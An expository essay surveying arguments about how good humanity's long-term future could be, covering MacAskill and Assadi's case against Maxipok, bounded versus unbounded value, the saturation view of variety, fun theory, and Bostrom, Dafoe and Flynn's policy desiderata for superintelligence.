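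Growing wealth could lead people to spend most of their resources on doing good. Most people want things for themselves but also care at least a little about doing good. Spending on oneself soon brings diminishing returns, whereas saving a second life matters about as much as saving the first. Suppose someone's satisfaction is ln *x* + 0.001*y*, where *x* is what they spend on themselves and *y* is what they spend on good causes. They keep their first 1,000 units of wealth, because up to that point spending another unit on themselves adds more satisfaction than giving it away, and they give the rest to good causes. A person with a million units therefore gives away 99.9 per cent, despite caring very little about morality. If future people are rich enough, everyone except those with no moral concern at all would give away most of their wealth.

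MacAskill and Assadi reply that this argument only shows that most resources will go to whichever desires are hardest to satisfy, and those desires need not be moral. Some people may want to live as long as possible, or to collect star systems as a hobby. One person who wants to be the richest alive can be satisfied, but if many people want this, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. People may also have the wrong moral aims, such as building endless temples to a favoured god.

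The very rich today provide a little evidence about this. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) puts the total wealth of billionaires at around $16 trillion. At a 5 per cent real return, that yields $800 billion a year, of which billionaires give away about $50 billion, or 6 per cent. This does not refute the argument, because billionaires are far poorer than the people it describes would be, but it gives no sign that people give away most of their money once their personal needs are met.

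The immortal dictator is a harder case for believers in convergence. The dictator might learn what is good and not care. If moral beliefs motivate people, a dictator who likes their present aims has a reason to avoid arguments that might change them. A dictator with no rivals would be free of the pressure from cultural evolution that might otherwise push every society towards the same form without anyone's moral insight. MacAskill and Assadi also expect advanced societies to understand such pressures well enough to coordinate against them.

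### A low ceiling on value

Dichotomy would also be true if value had a low upper limit, because near-best futures would then be easy to reach. Bounded total utilitarianism, for example, adds up everyone's well-being and applies a function that always rises with the total but never passes a fixed limit: *V* = *f*(*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ). If the limit is 100 and a pleasant, moderately large civilisation scores 96, filling the galaxy with more of the same can add at most 4. To a first approximation, humanity would then either die out early or get close to the limit.

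The view that a future without catastrophe is already close to the best fits common sense quite well. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "Common-sense utopia" with a hundred billion people alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody else. They live in whatever groups and cultures they choose, on a restored Earth or beyond it. Science advances safely, bargaining has replaced war, and animals and digital beings suffer very little. Few people would give up a guarantee of this future for a gamble with a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction. MacAskill and Assadi share that intuition.

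An upper limit on value also avoids some well-known problems with very large values. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with every toss. The average payout is infinite, so someone who maximised it would pay any price to play. If value has an upper limit, the most they would pay is finite, and tiny chances of enormous rewards no longer dominate every decision.

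But the ceiling has to be at a convenient height, low enough for most surviving futures to come close to it but high enough that the present world has not done so. If the present world were already close, there would be little reason to care so much about the long run. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, the happiness of ancient societies and distant aliens affects how much good a person can do today, which seems absurd. And if the universe is very large, humanity can change its total value only slightly. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so in practice the ceiling makes no difference.

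MacAskill and Assadi think very bad futures raise a further problem. In "Common-sense Infernotopia", all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. Suppose someone could create a technology that would either end this civilisation painlessly before the hellish period began or make the hell ten times as large. If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, they should create it only if the chance of the painless ending is above 90 per cent. (The paper defines *p* as the chance of the painless ending and gives the threshold as *p* below 0.1, which would be right only if *p* were the chance of the larger hell.) This answer is at least plausible, because a larger hell does seem worse roughly in proportion to its size, even though a utopia ten times as large doesn't seem ten times as good. There might therefore be a limit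 to how good a future can be but not to how bad it can be.

That would defeat this argument for Dichotomy, because bad futures could then be anywhere from slightly to unimaginably worse than nothing. There are about 10²² star systems within reach. If Common-sense utopia is already near the ceiling, and each star system could hold an Infernotopia, the worst future is more than 10²² times as bad as the best is good. Even a one in 10²² chance of the worst future would cancel out the certainty of the best. Anyone who accepted this would have to conclude that human survival is bad in expectation and that it might be best to promote extinction, contrary to Maxipok.

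One reader objected in an online discussion that vast numbers of lives not worth living are very unlikely, because people who can end their lives would do so. He made an exception for suffering created deliberately as a threat. This is a fair reason to think Infernotopia improbable, but nobody can be confident to one part in 10²² that future beings will always be able to end their lives. Giving badness a floor as well would be a better solution, though MacAskill thinks that is worse. In a world already close to the floor, more suffering would count for almost nothing, and the view would let people inflict any amount of it for a small benefit.

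### Whether the best use of resources far outstrips the rest

A civilisation might also lose almost all the value it could have achieved by using its resources for the wrong things. MacAskill and Assadi use "valorium" for whatever produces the most value per unit of resources. If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be the kind of computer that generates the most pleasure per joule. If nothing else produces nearly as much value per unit, a future full of valorium is enormously good, and nearly every other future is worth almost nothing by comparison.

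The claim can be tested by estimating how efficiently future people are likely to use resources, assuming there is no early extinction. Near-best uses are at least 90 per cent as efficient as the most efficient likely use. Ordinary uses do some good but are less than 90 per cent as efficient as a use must be to rank in the top thousandth. The claim is true if ordinary uses are, on average, worth less than a thousandth as much as near-best ones.

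How good the future is likely to be depends on how people are likely to use resources, and they will choose their uses for a reason. Even if almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless, it doesn't follow that future people will probably choose a worthless one. MacAskill and Assadi point out that almost no arrangement of matter is a working car either, yet nobody expects General Motors to fail to produce one.

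The evidence comes mostly from human experience. In one survey, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, and many gave much higher ratios. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have sacrificed the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. This suggests a few experiences may be far better than all the others. But a twofold gap between someone's top two experiences does not show that the best experiences are a thousand times better than ordinary ones, and people's memories of intensity are imprecise.

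Weber-Fechner laws suggest the opposite. They hold that the felt strength of a stimulus grows with the logarithm of its physical strength, so each doubling of a light's power adds the same amount of perceived brightness. There is some indication that pleasure behaves similarly, which would make extremely good experiences hard to produce. The two findings may be compatible, though, because the logarithmic relationship might hold within one kind of experience while some kinds are enormously more pleasurable than others. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that the joy of holding a new baby might exceed the pleasure of ice cream by many orders of magnitude, even if twins brought their parents less than twice as much joy as a single child.

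They also ask readers to choose between two options. The first is ten years as good as the best experiences of your life. The second is a 0.1 per cent chance of ten years of the best possible experience, and otherwise ten years about as good as being unconscious. Another version replaces the small chance with a guaranteed three days of the best possible experience, followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. Three days is about 0.08 per cent of ten years, so both versions test whether readers think the best possible experience is at least about a thousand times as good as the best that people have now. Most people would presumably choose the ten good years.

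That counts against an extreme gap, but people may be bad at imagining such experiences. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that evolution made pain more intense than joy because an animal can lose everything in a few minutes but can hardly ever gain as much. Minds with a different history might feel joy as intense as the worst human pain. Other theories of well-being give even less guidance, since nobody knows how to tell whether the deepest possible appreciation of beauty is a thousand times better than enjoying a sunset. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic, which seems right.

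### Dividing the future between groups

Even if one use of resources is vastly better than the rest, only some groups might pursue it. Suppose those groups control 30 per cent of all resources, and everyone else achieves a thousandth as much value per unit. The future then reaches 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0.1, or about 30 per cent of its possible value. A different division of resources would give 5 per cent or 80 per cent, so the future could fall anywhere in the range that is nearly empty according to Dichotomy.

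Such a division might last. MacAskill and Assadi think that a group holding a star system could probably defend it against a much richer attacker, because of the huge distances and the difficulty of aiming across them. Whoever first settles each region might then keep it indefinitely. If better values had slightly more influence at that point, so that the groups pursuing the best use got 31 per cent of resources instead of 30, this would add about 1 per cent of the possible value. That would be an enormous amount of good, even though losing it would not count as an existential catastrophe.

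A reader replied that dividing resources finely enough would make Dichotomy more likely. Suppose a thousand groups each have an independent 10 per cent chance of pursuing the best use. The share of groups that do will nearly always be between 8 and 12 per cent, and no one could easily change it. Futures in which humanity survives would then be much alike, and the main task would be to prevent extinction before the division.

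The reply fits the formal definition, which requires only that surviving futures cluster at some high value. But here they cluster at about a tenth of the best, which is far less than one might hope for. The assumption that the groups are independent also seems unrealistic, because they would share a history and perhaps the same AI advisers and settlement rules. An early change in any of these could raise or lower the share in many regions at once.

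MacAskill and Assadi's other general argument is that nobody knows enough to be confident in Dichotomy. Someone who gives it a 50 per cent chance, and otherwise expects the value of the future to fall anywhere between zero and the best, should spread half of their probability across the whole range. Their overall distribution is then no longer sharply divided into two clusters.

MacAskill and Assadi acknowledge a gap in this argument. If the best futures would be much better in a world where Dichotomy is true, those worlds might deserve most of the weight. That might be so if valorium is real, depending on how one compares value across moral theories. But someone who gives extra weight to a theory on which the best use is a thousand times better should also consider theories on which it is a hundred thousand or ten billion times better. Unless their confidence falls as fast as the claimed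 stakes rise, the theory that claims the highest stakes will always dominate. MacAskill and Assadi take this as a reason to distrust such comparisons. They have shown that Dichotomy is an unsafe assumption, but not that it is false.

### How narrow the target is

Even if we reject Dichotomy, surviving humans might typically achieve much or little of the possible value. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that by default they will achieve very little. They call a future "best feasible" if it is better than 99.99 per cent of the ways things could go. A "eutopia", or near-best future, achieves at least 90 per cent of the value of a best feasible future, and a "mostly-great" future achieves at least 50 per cent. They ask how likely a mostly-great future is if humanity survives but nobody makes a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best outcome.

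The essays measure a future's value by gambles, with near-term extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. A future is worth less than 0.5 if having it for certain would be worse than a fifty-fifty gamble between the best feasible future and extinction. This makes the claim more startling than it first appears, because it implies that such a gamble would be better than many futures that are wonderful in absolute terms. A footnote in Forethought's collected edition adds that one can hope for the gamble and still think it wrong to take, because imposing such risks on other people may be very wrong.

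Whether Common-sense utopia passes the 50 per cent mark depends on the moral view. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view "easygoing" if it counts many likely futures as mostly-great, and "fussy" if it counts very few. They find only one fairly narrow type of view that is easygoing.

| How the view measures value | What a mostly-great future requires | Type |
|---|---|---|
| No ceiling, with value proportional to resources | Most accessible galaxies, put to almost exactly the best use | Fussy |
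| A ceiling on the value of the whole universe | Much the same, because humanity's share is too small for the ceiling to matter | Fussy |
| A low ceiling on humanity's contribution, with good and bad things totalled separately | Almost nothing bad anywhere | Fussy |
| A low ceiling on humanity's contribution, with bad things subtracted from good ones first | A moderate surplus of good over bad | Easygoing |

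On the view in the top row, a mostly-great future requires an enormous scale. Humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and left the others unused would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value. The resources would also have to go to almost exactly the right thing. Even if most of them went to things a fifth as good as the best, the future would fall well short of mostly-great.

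A view that sets a low upper limit on value can be just as demanding if it totals good and bad things separately. Suppose Common-sense utopia, around a single star, is enough to get halfway to the upper limit, and bad things count in the same way. If a civilisation fills all 10²² star systems and uses one part in 10²² of its resources for something bad, that amounts to a whole star system of badness, which takes the total for bad things more than halfway to the lower limit. The future is then worth less than half of the maximum, however good everything else is. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, gives one part in 10²² as the fraction that is already too much.

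Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the ceiling avoids this, but creates another problem. If a million galaxies of misery exactly cancelled out a million galaxies of happiness, adding one Common-sense utopia around one star would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly-great one. One reader proposed multiplying average welfare by a function of population that levels off, so that one extra happy star system would barely matter. The reply was that this solves that problem but leaves others, including a tendency to favour extinction.

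These are real difficulties for easygoing views, but fussy views have difficulties too. Anyone who thinks value is proportional to resources must prefer a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, to a guaranteed Common-sense utopia. Many people will find that at least as hard to accept as the tipping problem. Moorhouse and MacAskill show that easygoing views are unusual, but this is only weak evidence that they are wrong.

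People who are unsure which view is right must decide how to combine them. Suppose someone divides their confidence equally between a view without a ceiling, on which Common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001, and two views with ceilings, on which it is worth 0.8. The average is about 0.53, just enough for a mostly-great future. Moorhouse and MacAskill object to this method because it assumes that the best feasible future matters equally on every view. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone using this method would have had to cut the weight of the view without a ceiling to less than a billionth of what it had been, only because there was more universe to fill. The methods that Moorhouse and MacAskill prefer give that view more influence, which makes a mostly-great future a narrow target again. But they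 admit that such comparisons are difficult and don't draw strong conclusions from them.

### Flaws that multiply

Moorhouse and MacAskill's less technical argument is that a future can contain a serious flaw that its inhabitants don't notice. They call such a flaw a "moral catastrophe", meaning a large loss of value, whether or not many people are to blame for it. They observe that most people since the agricultural revolution have lived amid slavery, the subjugation of women or other great wrongs, which often seemed normal even to the victims. They think the same is true today, and that the harm from factory farming alone may outweigh most or all of the gains in human well-being.

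Abundance would not necessarily remove such flaws. People might own digital minds as they now own software, and so treat them much worse than they should. Or they might give digital minds full voting rights and soon find themselves outvoted, which would be a disaster if human values matter in some special way. A free and peaceful society might ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, as most countries now ban recreational drugs. It might also let whoever first reaches resources in space keep them. In many of these cases, no option is safe on every reasonable moral view. People might not be unhappy about any of this, especially if they can engineer their preferences to suit their circumstances.

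The number of possible flaws matters a great deal if the value of a future is the product of several factors. Suppose there are five independent factors, and a society achieves 60 per cent on each. Its total is 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent of the maximum, whereas averaging the factors would give 60 per cent. Moorhouse and MacAskill use a toy model in which each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48.

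Multiplication makes sense for some pairs of factors. A vast population whose lives contain nothing of value is worthless on most views, and so is a wonderful kind of life that nobody lives. Moorhouse and MacAskill also give the analogy of a person who has everything except good health, and whose chronic pain spoils much of the rest. But other factors, such as diversity, may add to the value of happiness instead of multiplying it. The factors are also unlikely to be independent, since a society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably get other things right too. That would make very good futures more common than the model implies.

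In the discussion of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a reader raised a different problem. If value depends on a great many factors, fixing one leaves all the others wrong. Raising the future from a ten-billionth of the best to a billionth is a tenfold improvement, but a tiny gain compared with preventing catastrophe in a world that would otherwise reach the best future. MacAskill replied that this is true with 100 factors but perhaps not with five. In the example above, perfecting one of five factors raises the total from 8 to 13 per cent. Raising all five from 60 to 70 per cent brings it to 17, so something that improves many decisions at once could do more than solving any single problem.

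### Whether people would aim for it

Even if very few possible futures are close to the best, we are more likely to reach one if people aim for it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but there are many aeroplanes because people set out to build them. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider whether most people would come to understand what makes a future good and want to bring it about. The desire they have in mind is to do good, whatever that turns out to be, which is different from wanting something particular that one happens to think good, such as helping the poor.

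People agree on a lot, but mainly on things like health and wealth, which are useful for almost any purpose. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral views to people who set off from the same place in different directions. They are still close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares about satisfying preferences would recommend similar lives today, but not with advanced technology.

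Past moral progress is also a weaker reason for optimism than it seems. Modern people naturally approve of the changes that produced their own values. Many great reforms depended on oppressed groups protesting and organising. Chickens cannot do this, and digital minds might never do it if their makers designed them to enjoy serving.

Superintelligent advisers could correct many factual and logical errors. But people may choose advisers who share their outlook, as politicians do now, and may ignore advice they dislike. For example, someone might buy their partner a birthday present even though they suspect that years of ethical reflection would lead them to give the money to strangers.

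Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument is about the nature of morality. If there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks, they may well be strange and unwelcome, so people could discover them without wanting to act on them. If there are no such facts, it is hard to see why people with different starting points would agree precisely enough. Two people might both decide that only pleasure matters and still disagree about which experiences are best, or which physical systems produce them most efficiently. On a fussy view, even that disagreement could mean that each of them loses most of the value they hoped for.

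A reader suggested that people who sincerely want to do good, but are unsure what it is, would come to agree as they pooled their evidence. This seems plausible if they believe there is an answer to discover. But it doesn't apply to people who want something in particular. Someone who wants to help chickens and someone who wants to help cows would still disagree after sharing all their information.

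Moorhouse and MacAskill have more hope for trade. A minority with the right values, perhaps as small as one person in a million, could bargain with everyone else. If most people want Common-sense utopia and a few want to fill the universe with as much happiness as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies. Both would get almost everything they wanted. Superintelligence might make such agreements easier to find and impossible to break.

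Trade works less well between groups that both want as many resources as they can get. Unless they found a use of resources that suited both, each would lose something it values in direct proportion to what the other gains. Groups with similar moral views may even gain less from trade than groups with very different ones. For example, two people who believe in worship but serve different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

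Threats could also make bargaining harmful. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can threaten to mistreat them unless he gives her resources. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, he will consider the world worse than if she had never existed. If he gives in, he may lose most of what he has. On views that total good and bad separately, even a small share of resources spent on executed threats could ruin an otherwise excellent future. Forethought therefore recommends trying hard to prevent threats, even if doing so has downsides. If that succeeded, trade could achieve a mostly-great future on views with low ceilings, and the main difficulty would be views without a ceiling. Trade would also fail if a few people seized all the power, or if a majority banned what the minority most valued.

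Humanity is unlikely to reach a near-best future if nobody aims at it. Self-interest has made the world much richer without anyone intending it, but it gives people little reason to create good lives for others, or experiences that only a very different kind of mind could have.

These arguments led MacAskill to revise his estimate of how much of the possible value humanity would achieve, in expectation, if it survived. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he put it below 1 per cent. He later raised it to nearly 10 per cent, then settled on a range of 5 to 10 per cent after further analysis. He did not derive these figures from a model, and someone with an easygoing view could reasonably give a much higher one.

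### Whether bad lock-ins are catastrophes anyway

After Forethought published *Against Maxipok*, a summary of MacAskill and Assadi's paper, one reader defended a weaker version of Dichotomy. The reader thought the formal version was implausibly strong and doubted that Bostrom would have accepted it. On the weaker version, most of the things people could lock in that would predictably move humanity away from the best outcomes would leave less than 10 per cent of the value otherwise available, and so would themselves be existential catastrophes. The reader stressed "most", and accepted that an even division of the universe between good and indifferent civilisations would be an exception.

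This version is easier to believe than the original. It fits the idea that a single serious flaw can spoil a future, and it allows that humanity could survive in comfort but achieve very little. If it is true, people who try to prevent bad lock-ins and people who try to reduce existential risk are largely doing the same work. Even so, avoiding such lock-ins would not necessarily bring humanity close to the best future, since people might never discover what that future is, or never want it.

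The weaker claim also depends on the size of each loss. In the example with five factors, each flaw removes 40 per cent of the value that the others leave. A loss of that size is too small to count as an existential catastrophe, even at Greaves's more lenient threshold of 50 per cent, but all five flaws together leave only 8 per cent of the value.

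## What a desirable future is said to contain

How close a future comes to the best possible future depends on what counts as good, and people who hope for a good future hold very different views about that. Most start with individual lives and say that a future is good if the beings in it fare well. But they disagree about what faring well means, how to add many lives together, and whether it matters if the lives are all alike.

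### Pleasure, preferences and lists

Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three families. Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Preference theorists think it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Objective-list theorists think some things, such as friendship, knowledge, achievement and the appreciation of beauty, make a life better even for someone who neither wants nor enjoys them.

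Today these theories mostly favour the same lives, because people tend to want the things on the usual lists and to enjoy having them. Technology that can redesign minds would make the theories favour different lives. If pleasure is all that matters, a future needs only minds that feel wonderful, whatever they know or do. In the comments on Yudkowsky's *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), an essay of advice for people imagining good futures, one reader described an afterlife in which the saved and the damned go into the same fiery pit, but the saved have altered brains that enjoy it. Hedonism implies that the saved are doing very well.

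Preference theorists think a good future is one in which people get what they want, but whoever builds a mind can choose what it wants. A civilisation could create many beings who desire only what it already has. Some preference theorists count only the desires that someone would keep after informed reflection. This helps when somebody has tampered with a human's desires. But a mind designed from scratch had no earlier desires, and it might endorse the ones it was given however much it reflected.

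Objective-list theorists can criticise all these futures, since none of them needs to contain much knowledge or achievement. But they have difficulty justifying the list, especially for minds very unlike ours. Friendship, for example, may be good for humans because of the kind of animal humans are, in which case it might not be good for other minds.

### How many lives, and how similar

Even people who agree about wellbeing need a way to compare futures of different sizes. *Population Ethics*, an online introduction, surveys five approaches, including the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, and the average view. On the total view, a world of a trillion people at a welfare level of 1, whose lives are barely worth living, is better than a world of ten billion people at a level of 90, because its total wellbeing is 1,000 billion rather than 900 billion. The philosopher Derek Parfit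 called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion. As an article from Oxford Uehiro states it, for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better.

The average view avoids this but has other odd results. If everyone alive is in torment at −100, adding people at −90 counts as an improvement because it raises the average.

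In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft based on joint work with Christian Tarsney, MacAskill raises a newer problem. He describes a world called Variety, where a vast number of people lead very good lives that differ in almost every way. Another world, Homogeneity, has the same number of people, but each is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. Most readers will probably prefer Variety, yet two widely accepted principles imply that Homogeneity is better. The first is the Pareto principle, by which raising everyone in Variety to the level of its best-off member is an improvement, because it helps many people and harms nobody. The second is that nothing matters except how many people are at each welfare level. The improved world matches Homogeneity in this respect, so the two are equally good, and Homogeneity is therefore better than the original Variety.

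No society has faced this choice, because enforcing uniformity has tended to make people worse off. Digital minds could change that. A civilisation could copy the mind that produces welfare most efficiently, a form of the "valorium" in the previous section, as many times as physics allows. That would be the best possible future under nearly every existing theory of population ethics.

MacAskill argues that variety is good in itself. Someone who could live for an extremely long time would probably not choose to repeat their best moment forever, even if they would never get bored. Michelangelo's *David* also seems to matter more than its thousandth replica. Sceptics can reply that variety is merely useful, because it helps people learn and hedges against uncertainty about what is best. MacAskill grants both points but says that Homogeneity still seems worse to him. It is hard to know how much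 of that reaction would remain if people could set aside variety's usefulness.

### The saturation view

MacAskill accounts for variety by comparing the possible kinds of experience to points on a colour wheel, with a small light above each. A happy experience sends current to the light above its own point and to the lights nearby. Each increase in current brightens a light less than the one before, and the brightness never passes a fixed limit. The value of a world is the total brightness from good experiences minus a corresponding total for bad ones.

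In a simplified version, the wheel has nine cells, and a cell with current *x* has brightness *x*/(*x* + 1). Three units of current in one cell give a brightness of 0.75, while one unit in each of three cells gives a total of 1.5. Copies of a single kind of life can light at most six cells, their own and its neighbours, so a monoculture is never worth more than 6, however large it grows, while a varied world can approach 9.

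This also blocks the Repugnant Conclusion. In the simplified version, barely good experiences all light the same single cell, so a world that contains nothing else is never worth more than 1. But this depends on assuming that barely good experiences cover only a small part of the wheel. MacAskill offers some independent support for the assumption, noting that riding a bike can be barely pleasant while a flash of creative insight cannot. He also says that one may adopt it simply because it gives the right verdict. Insofar as it is adopted for that reason, the view fits the intuition against the Repugnant Conclusion but does not explain it.

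MacAskill prefers to count experiences instead of whole lives. If lives were the units, people with unusual lives would have a stronger claim to assistance than people with ordinary ones, even when the ordinary people were worse off. Counting experiences still allows a version of the Repugnant Conclusion in which huge joys and miseries almost cancel out within each life, but he does not find that version repugnant.

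Because this view puts a ceiling on value, tiny chances of enormous rewards no longer dominate, as with other such ceilings. In the nine-cell example, a guaranteed world worth 6 beats any gamble that offers less than a two-thirds chance of a better world and nothing otherwise. But the ceiling may be very high, since the full view could have trillions of trillions of cells. In *The Saturation View*, a later reply to readers under the same title, MacAskill takes this as another reason to think that a near-best future is a narrow target. On this view, common-sense utopia would achieve only a small fraction of the possible value, as would even a joyful and diverse civilisation if all its lives were human or inspired by human life.

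The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes particular people worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill replies that anyone who values art or nature for its own sake must accept similar trade-offs. He adds that a person who chooses a varied life also makes some moments less good than they could have been, without wronging those moments. This second reply works only if the boundaries between people matter as little as the boundaries between moments in one life, which many people deny.

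Another reader thought a better theory of wellbeing would mostly solve the problem. If relationships make lives go well, and the best relationships need people who differ, copying one individual would not maximise welfare. A civilisation would have to copy whole communities, perhaps an improved Earth, and the reader did not find that obviously worse than a more varied universe.

Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* raises a more basic objection. It argues that variety is valuable because people discover what is worth caring about by living their own lives, so nobody could map experiences in advance and score a world against that map. The view it criticizes doesn't require anyone to have such a map, but it does assume that there are facts about how similar and how good experiences are. That view would also value a set of experiences that a planner had installed in people as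 highly as one they had found for themselves.

### Challenge and purpose

Yudkowsky's "fun theory" is about what people would do all day once they had everything they needed. According to LessWrong's *fun theory* page, it aims to preserve curiosity and the love of learning while avoiding the boredom that greatly enhanced minds could face if they ran out of challenges. *31 Laws of Fun* condenses the theory into advice for writers. It advises them to imagine a typical day months after the good news arrives, because the promise of gold-paved streets and no more work thrills a tired peasant, but living that way may soon grow dull.

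Yudkowsky wants a good future to have less drudgery but more work that is demanding. He thinks people should do things with their own brains and bodies, or with tools they understand how to build, and become stronger over time. Their actions should have lasting consequences, because playing one superb video game after another does not make a life story. They should not have to compete with vastly superior beings or spend their lives resisting dangerously addictive temptations. He also considers artificially perfect romantic partners a mistake, because dealing with other people is one of the most complex things humans do.

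A hedonist could accept nearly all of this as a claim about psychology, since humans who lack challenge get bored and unhappy. Fun theory becomes a separate criterion only if challenge still matters even for people who could be altered not to need it. Yudkowsky leaves this partly open. He says people overshadowed by superior minds could have their emotions changed so that they didn't mind being unnecessary, but he advises changing the environment first and preferring small changes to large ones.

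Bostrom takes up the same problem in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He imagines a "solved world", in which technology is fully developed and society is well run. Machines would do all the paid work, and many unpaid activities would also lose their practical point. People would not need to exercise if a pill kept them fit, or to study if they could acquire knowledge directly. Bostrom thinks a good deal could remain: pleasure, rich experiences, activities done for their own sake, goals that people adopt much as they adopt the goal of a game, and traditions and relationships in which it matters who does something. Such purposes may feel thin compared with curing a disease, though few people would want others to stay ill so that they could have that purpose.

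*31 Laws of Fun* argues that altruists would find few victims to rescue in a good future, but could still care about friends, truth, freedom and shared projects.

### Why descriptions of utopia put people off

Readers often dislike utopias even when they approve of everything in them. Yudkowsky cites George Orwell's complaint that the inhabitants of perfect worlds have no spontaneous gaiety and are usually rather repulsive. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggests in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* (2021) that such worlds tend to sound dull because nobody in them faces much conflict, homogeneous because everyone seems to live the same way, and alien because they differ so much from what readers know. The dullness and homogeneity are partly failures of description. A short account of a world with room for many ways of life will usually show only one of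 them.

Strangeness is a harder problem, because a much better future probably would be strange. *Eutopia is Scary*, another essay by Yudkowsky, argues that the early 21st century would amaze, disgust and frighten Benjamin Franklin, even though life has improved. Yudkowsky therefore thinks that an imagined world is probably not ambitious enough if its author finds it wholly familiar and comforting. A reader of *31 Laws of Fun* asked how anyone knows that the changes since Franklin's day are improvements. Some of them might horrify him because they are horrifying. That seems right, so a reader's discomfort is weak evidence of whether a future is good or bad.

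MacAskill doubts that anyone yet knows what the best futures would be like, which is another reason for distrust. He thinks this ignorance explains why philosophers' utopias soon look dystopian, according to Wiblin (2026), in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws a more hopeful lesson from the same ignorance in *Actually possible* (2021). He treats a profoundly better world as a real possibility, as concrete as the present one, and takes the best moments of people's lives as hints of how much better life could be. Such moments show that life can be far better than it usually is, but they are a poor guide to what a whole society should contain, because people can have them in almost any kind of society.

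### Desiderata for policy on superintelligence

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) try to avoid choosing between theories of value by looking for ways superintelligence should change people's priorities, whatever those priorities are now. They call this a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical term for a map with an arrow at every point. People who care a lot about economic equality and people who care a little start at different points, but the arrival of superintelligence may give both a reason to move in the same direction. The paper arrives at twelve desiderata in four groups.

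| Group | What policy should secure |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Expeditious progress; AI safety; stabilisation if a failure of global coordination would otherwise be catastrophic; little turbulence |
| Allocation | Benefits for everyone; "epsilon-magnanimity"; reasonable continuity in who holds wealth and power |
| Population | No mistreatment of sentient digital minds; coordinated decisions about creating new beings |
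| Process | Wisdom, fresh thinking and technical understanding; speed and decisiveness; adaptable rules and norms |

One argument for universal benefit is fairness. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would still bear her share of the risk from superintelligence, so she should receive a share of the gains if things go well. Another is prudence, since nobody knows who will build superintelligence, and most people would much rather be sure of controlling their own life than take a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten lives.

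"Epsilon-magnanimity" means meeting a wide range of uncontroversial goals once this takes only a tiny fraction of total resources. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that 5 per cent of world output could pay everyone $40,000 a year if the economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, which takes about six doublings. In such a world, it may hardly matter whether a super-rich state gives away 0.1 per cent or 10 per cent of its income, as long as it gives something. The priority would then be to make sure that everyone with power is at least slightly generous, whereas today it may be more important to make people more generous.

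The population desiderata arise because digital minds could multiply almost instantly. If anyone could create as many digital children as they liked and the state had to support them, the system would soon collapse. Without limits, income per head could fall close to subsistence. One solution is to require anyone creating a new mind to first set aside enough money for it to live decently. Similarly, if voters can be copied, a society must deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new voters, or let the rich buy elections by copying themselves.

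The process desiderata concern how people decide rather than what a future contains. They include adaptability because familiar norms may stop working. For example, consent would protect people poorly if an AI system could persuade almost anyone to agree to almost anything.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn achieve a good deal of agreement partly by leaving the hard trade-offs open. Stabilisation might require intensive global surveillance, which could also serve the permanent dictatorship that most people in this field fear. Rapid progress matters much more to people who hope new medicine will arrive in time to save their own lives than to those who care mainly about the distant future. People who put preventing suffering first may not want humanity to spread through the galaxies at all.

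### Extreme suffering in a vast good future

Suffering-focused views prioritize preventing suffering over creating happiness, and some hold that no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering. The argument for these views starts with the number of people who could exist. Bostrom and his co-authors estimate that the resources within humanity's reach could support about 10³⁵ human lives. If only one life in a billion consisted of extreme suffering, there would be 10²⁶ such lives, about a million billion times as many people as have ever lived. On the total view, their suffering would barely lower the value of a future in which everyone else was happy.

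Scale alone doesn't show that the trade is wrong, because the happiness is just as vast. The main objection is that different people would have the happiness and the suffering. Someone who endures a painful operation benefits later, but a being whose whole life is torment gets nothing from the joy of others, and nobody can compensate them afterwards, as fairness would require for the girl in Azerbaijan. Knutsson, a philosopher who defends this kind of view, thinks it would be immoral to make happy people happier at the expense of someone else's suffering. Gustaf Arrhenius has proved theorems often taken to show that no theory of population can be satisfactory. According to Knutsson, most of them assume that a satisfactory theory must allow such trades, so they pose no problem for anyone who rejects the trades.

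Critics reply that people make these trades all the time. Any society that builds roads knows that some people will die horribly on them. But road users also benefit from roads, and most would accept the risk, whereas a tormented digital mind is given no chance to consent.

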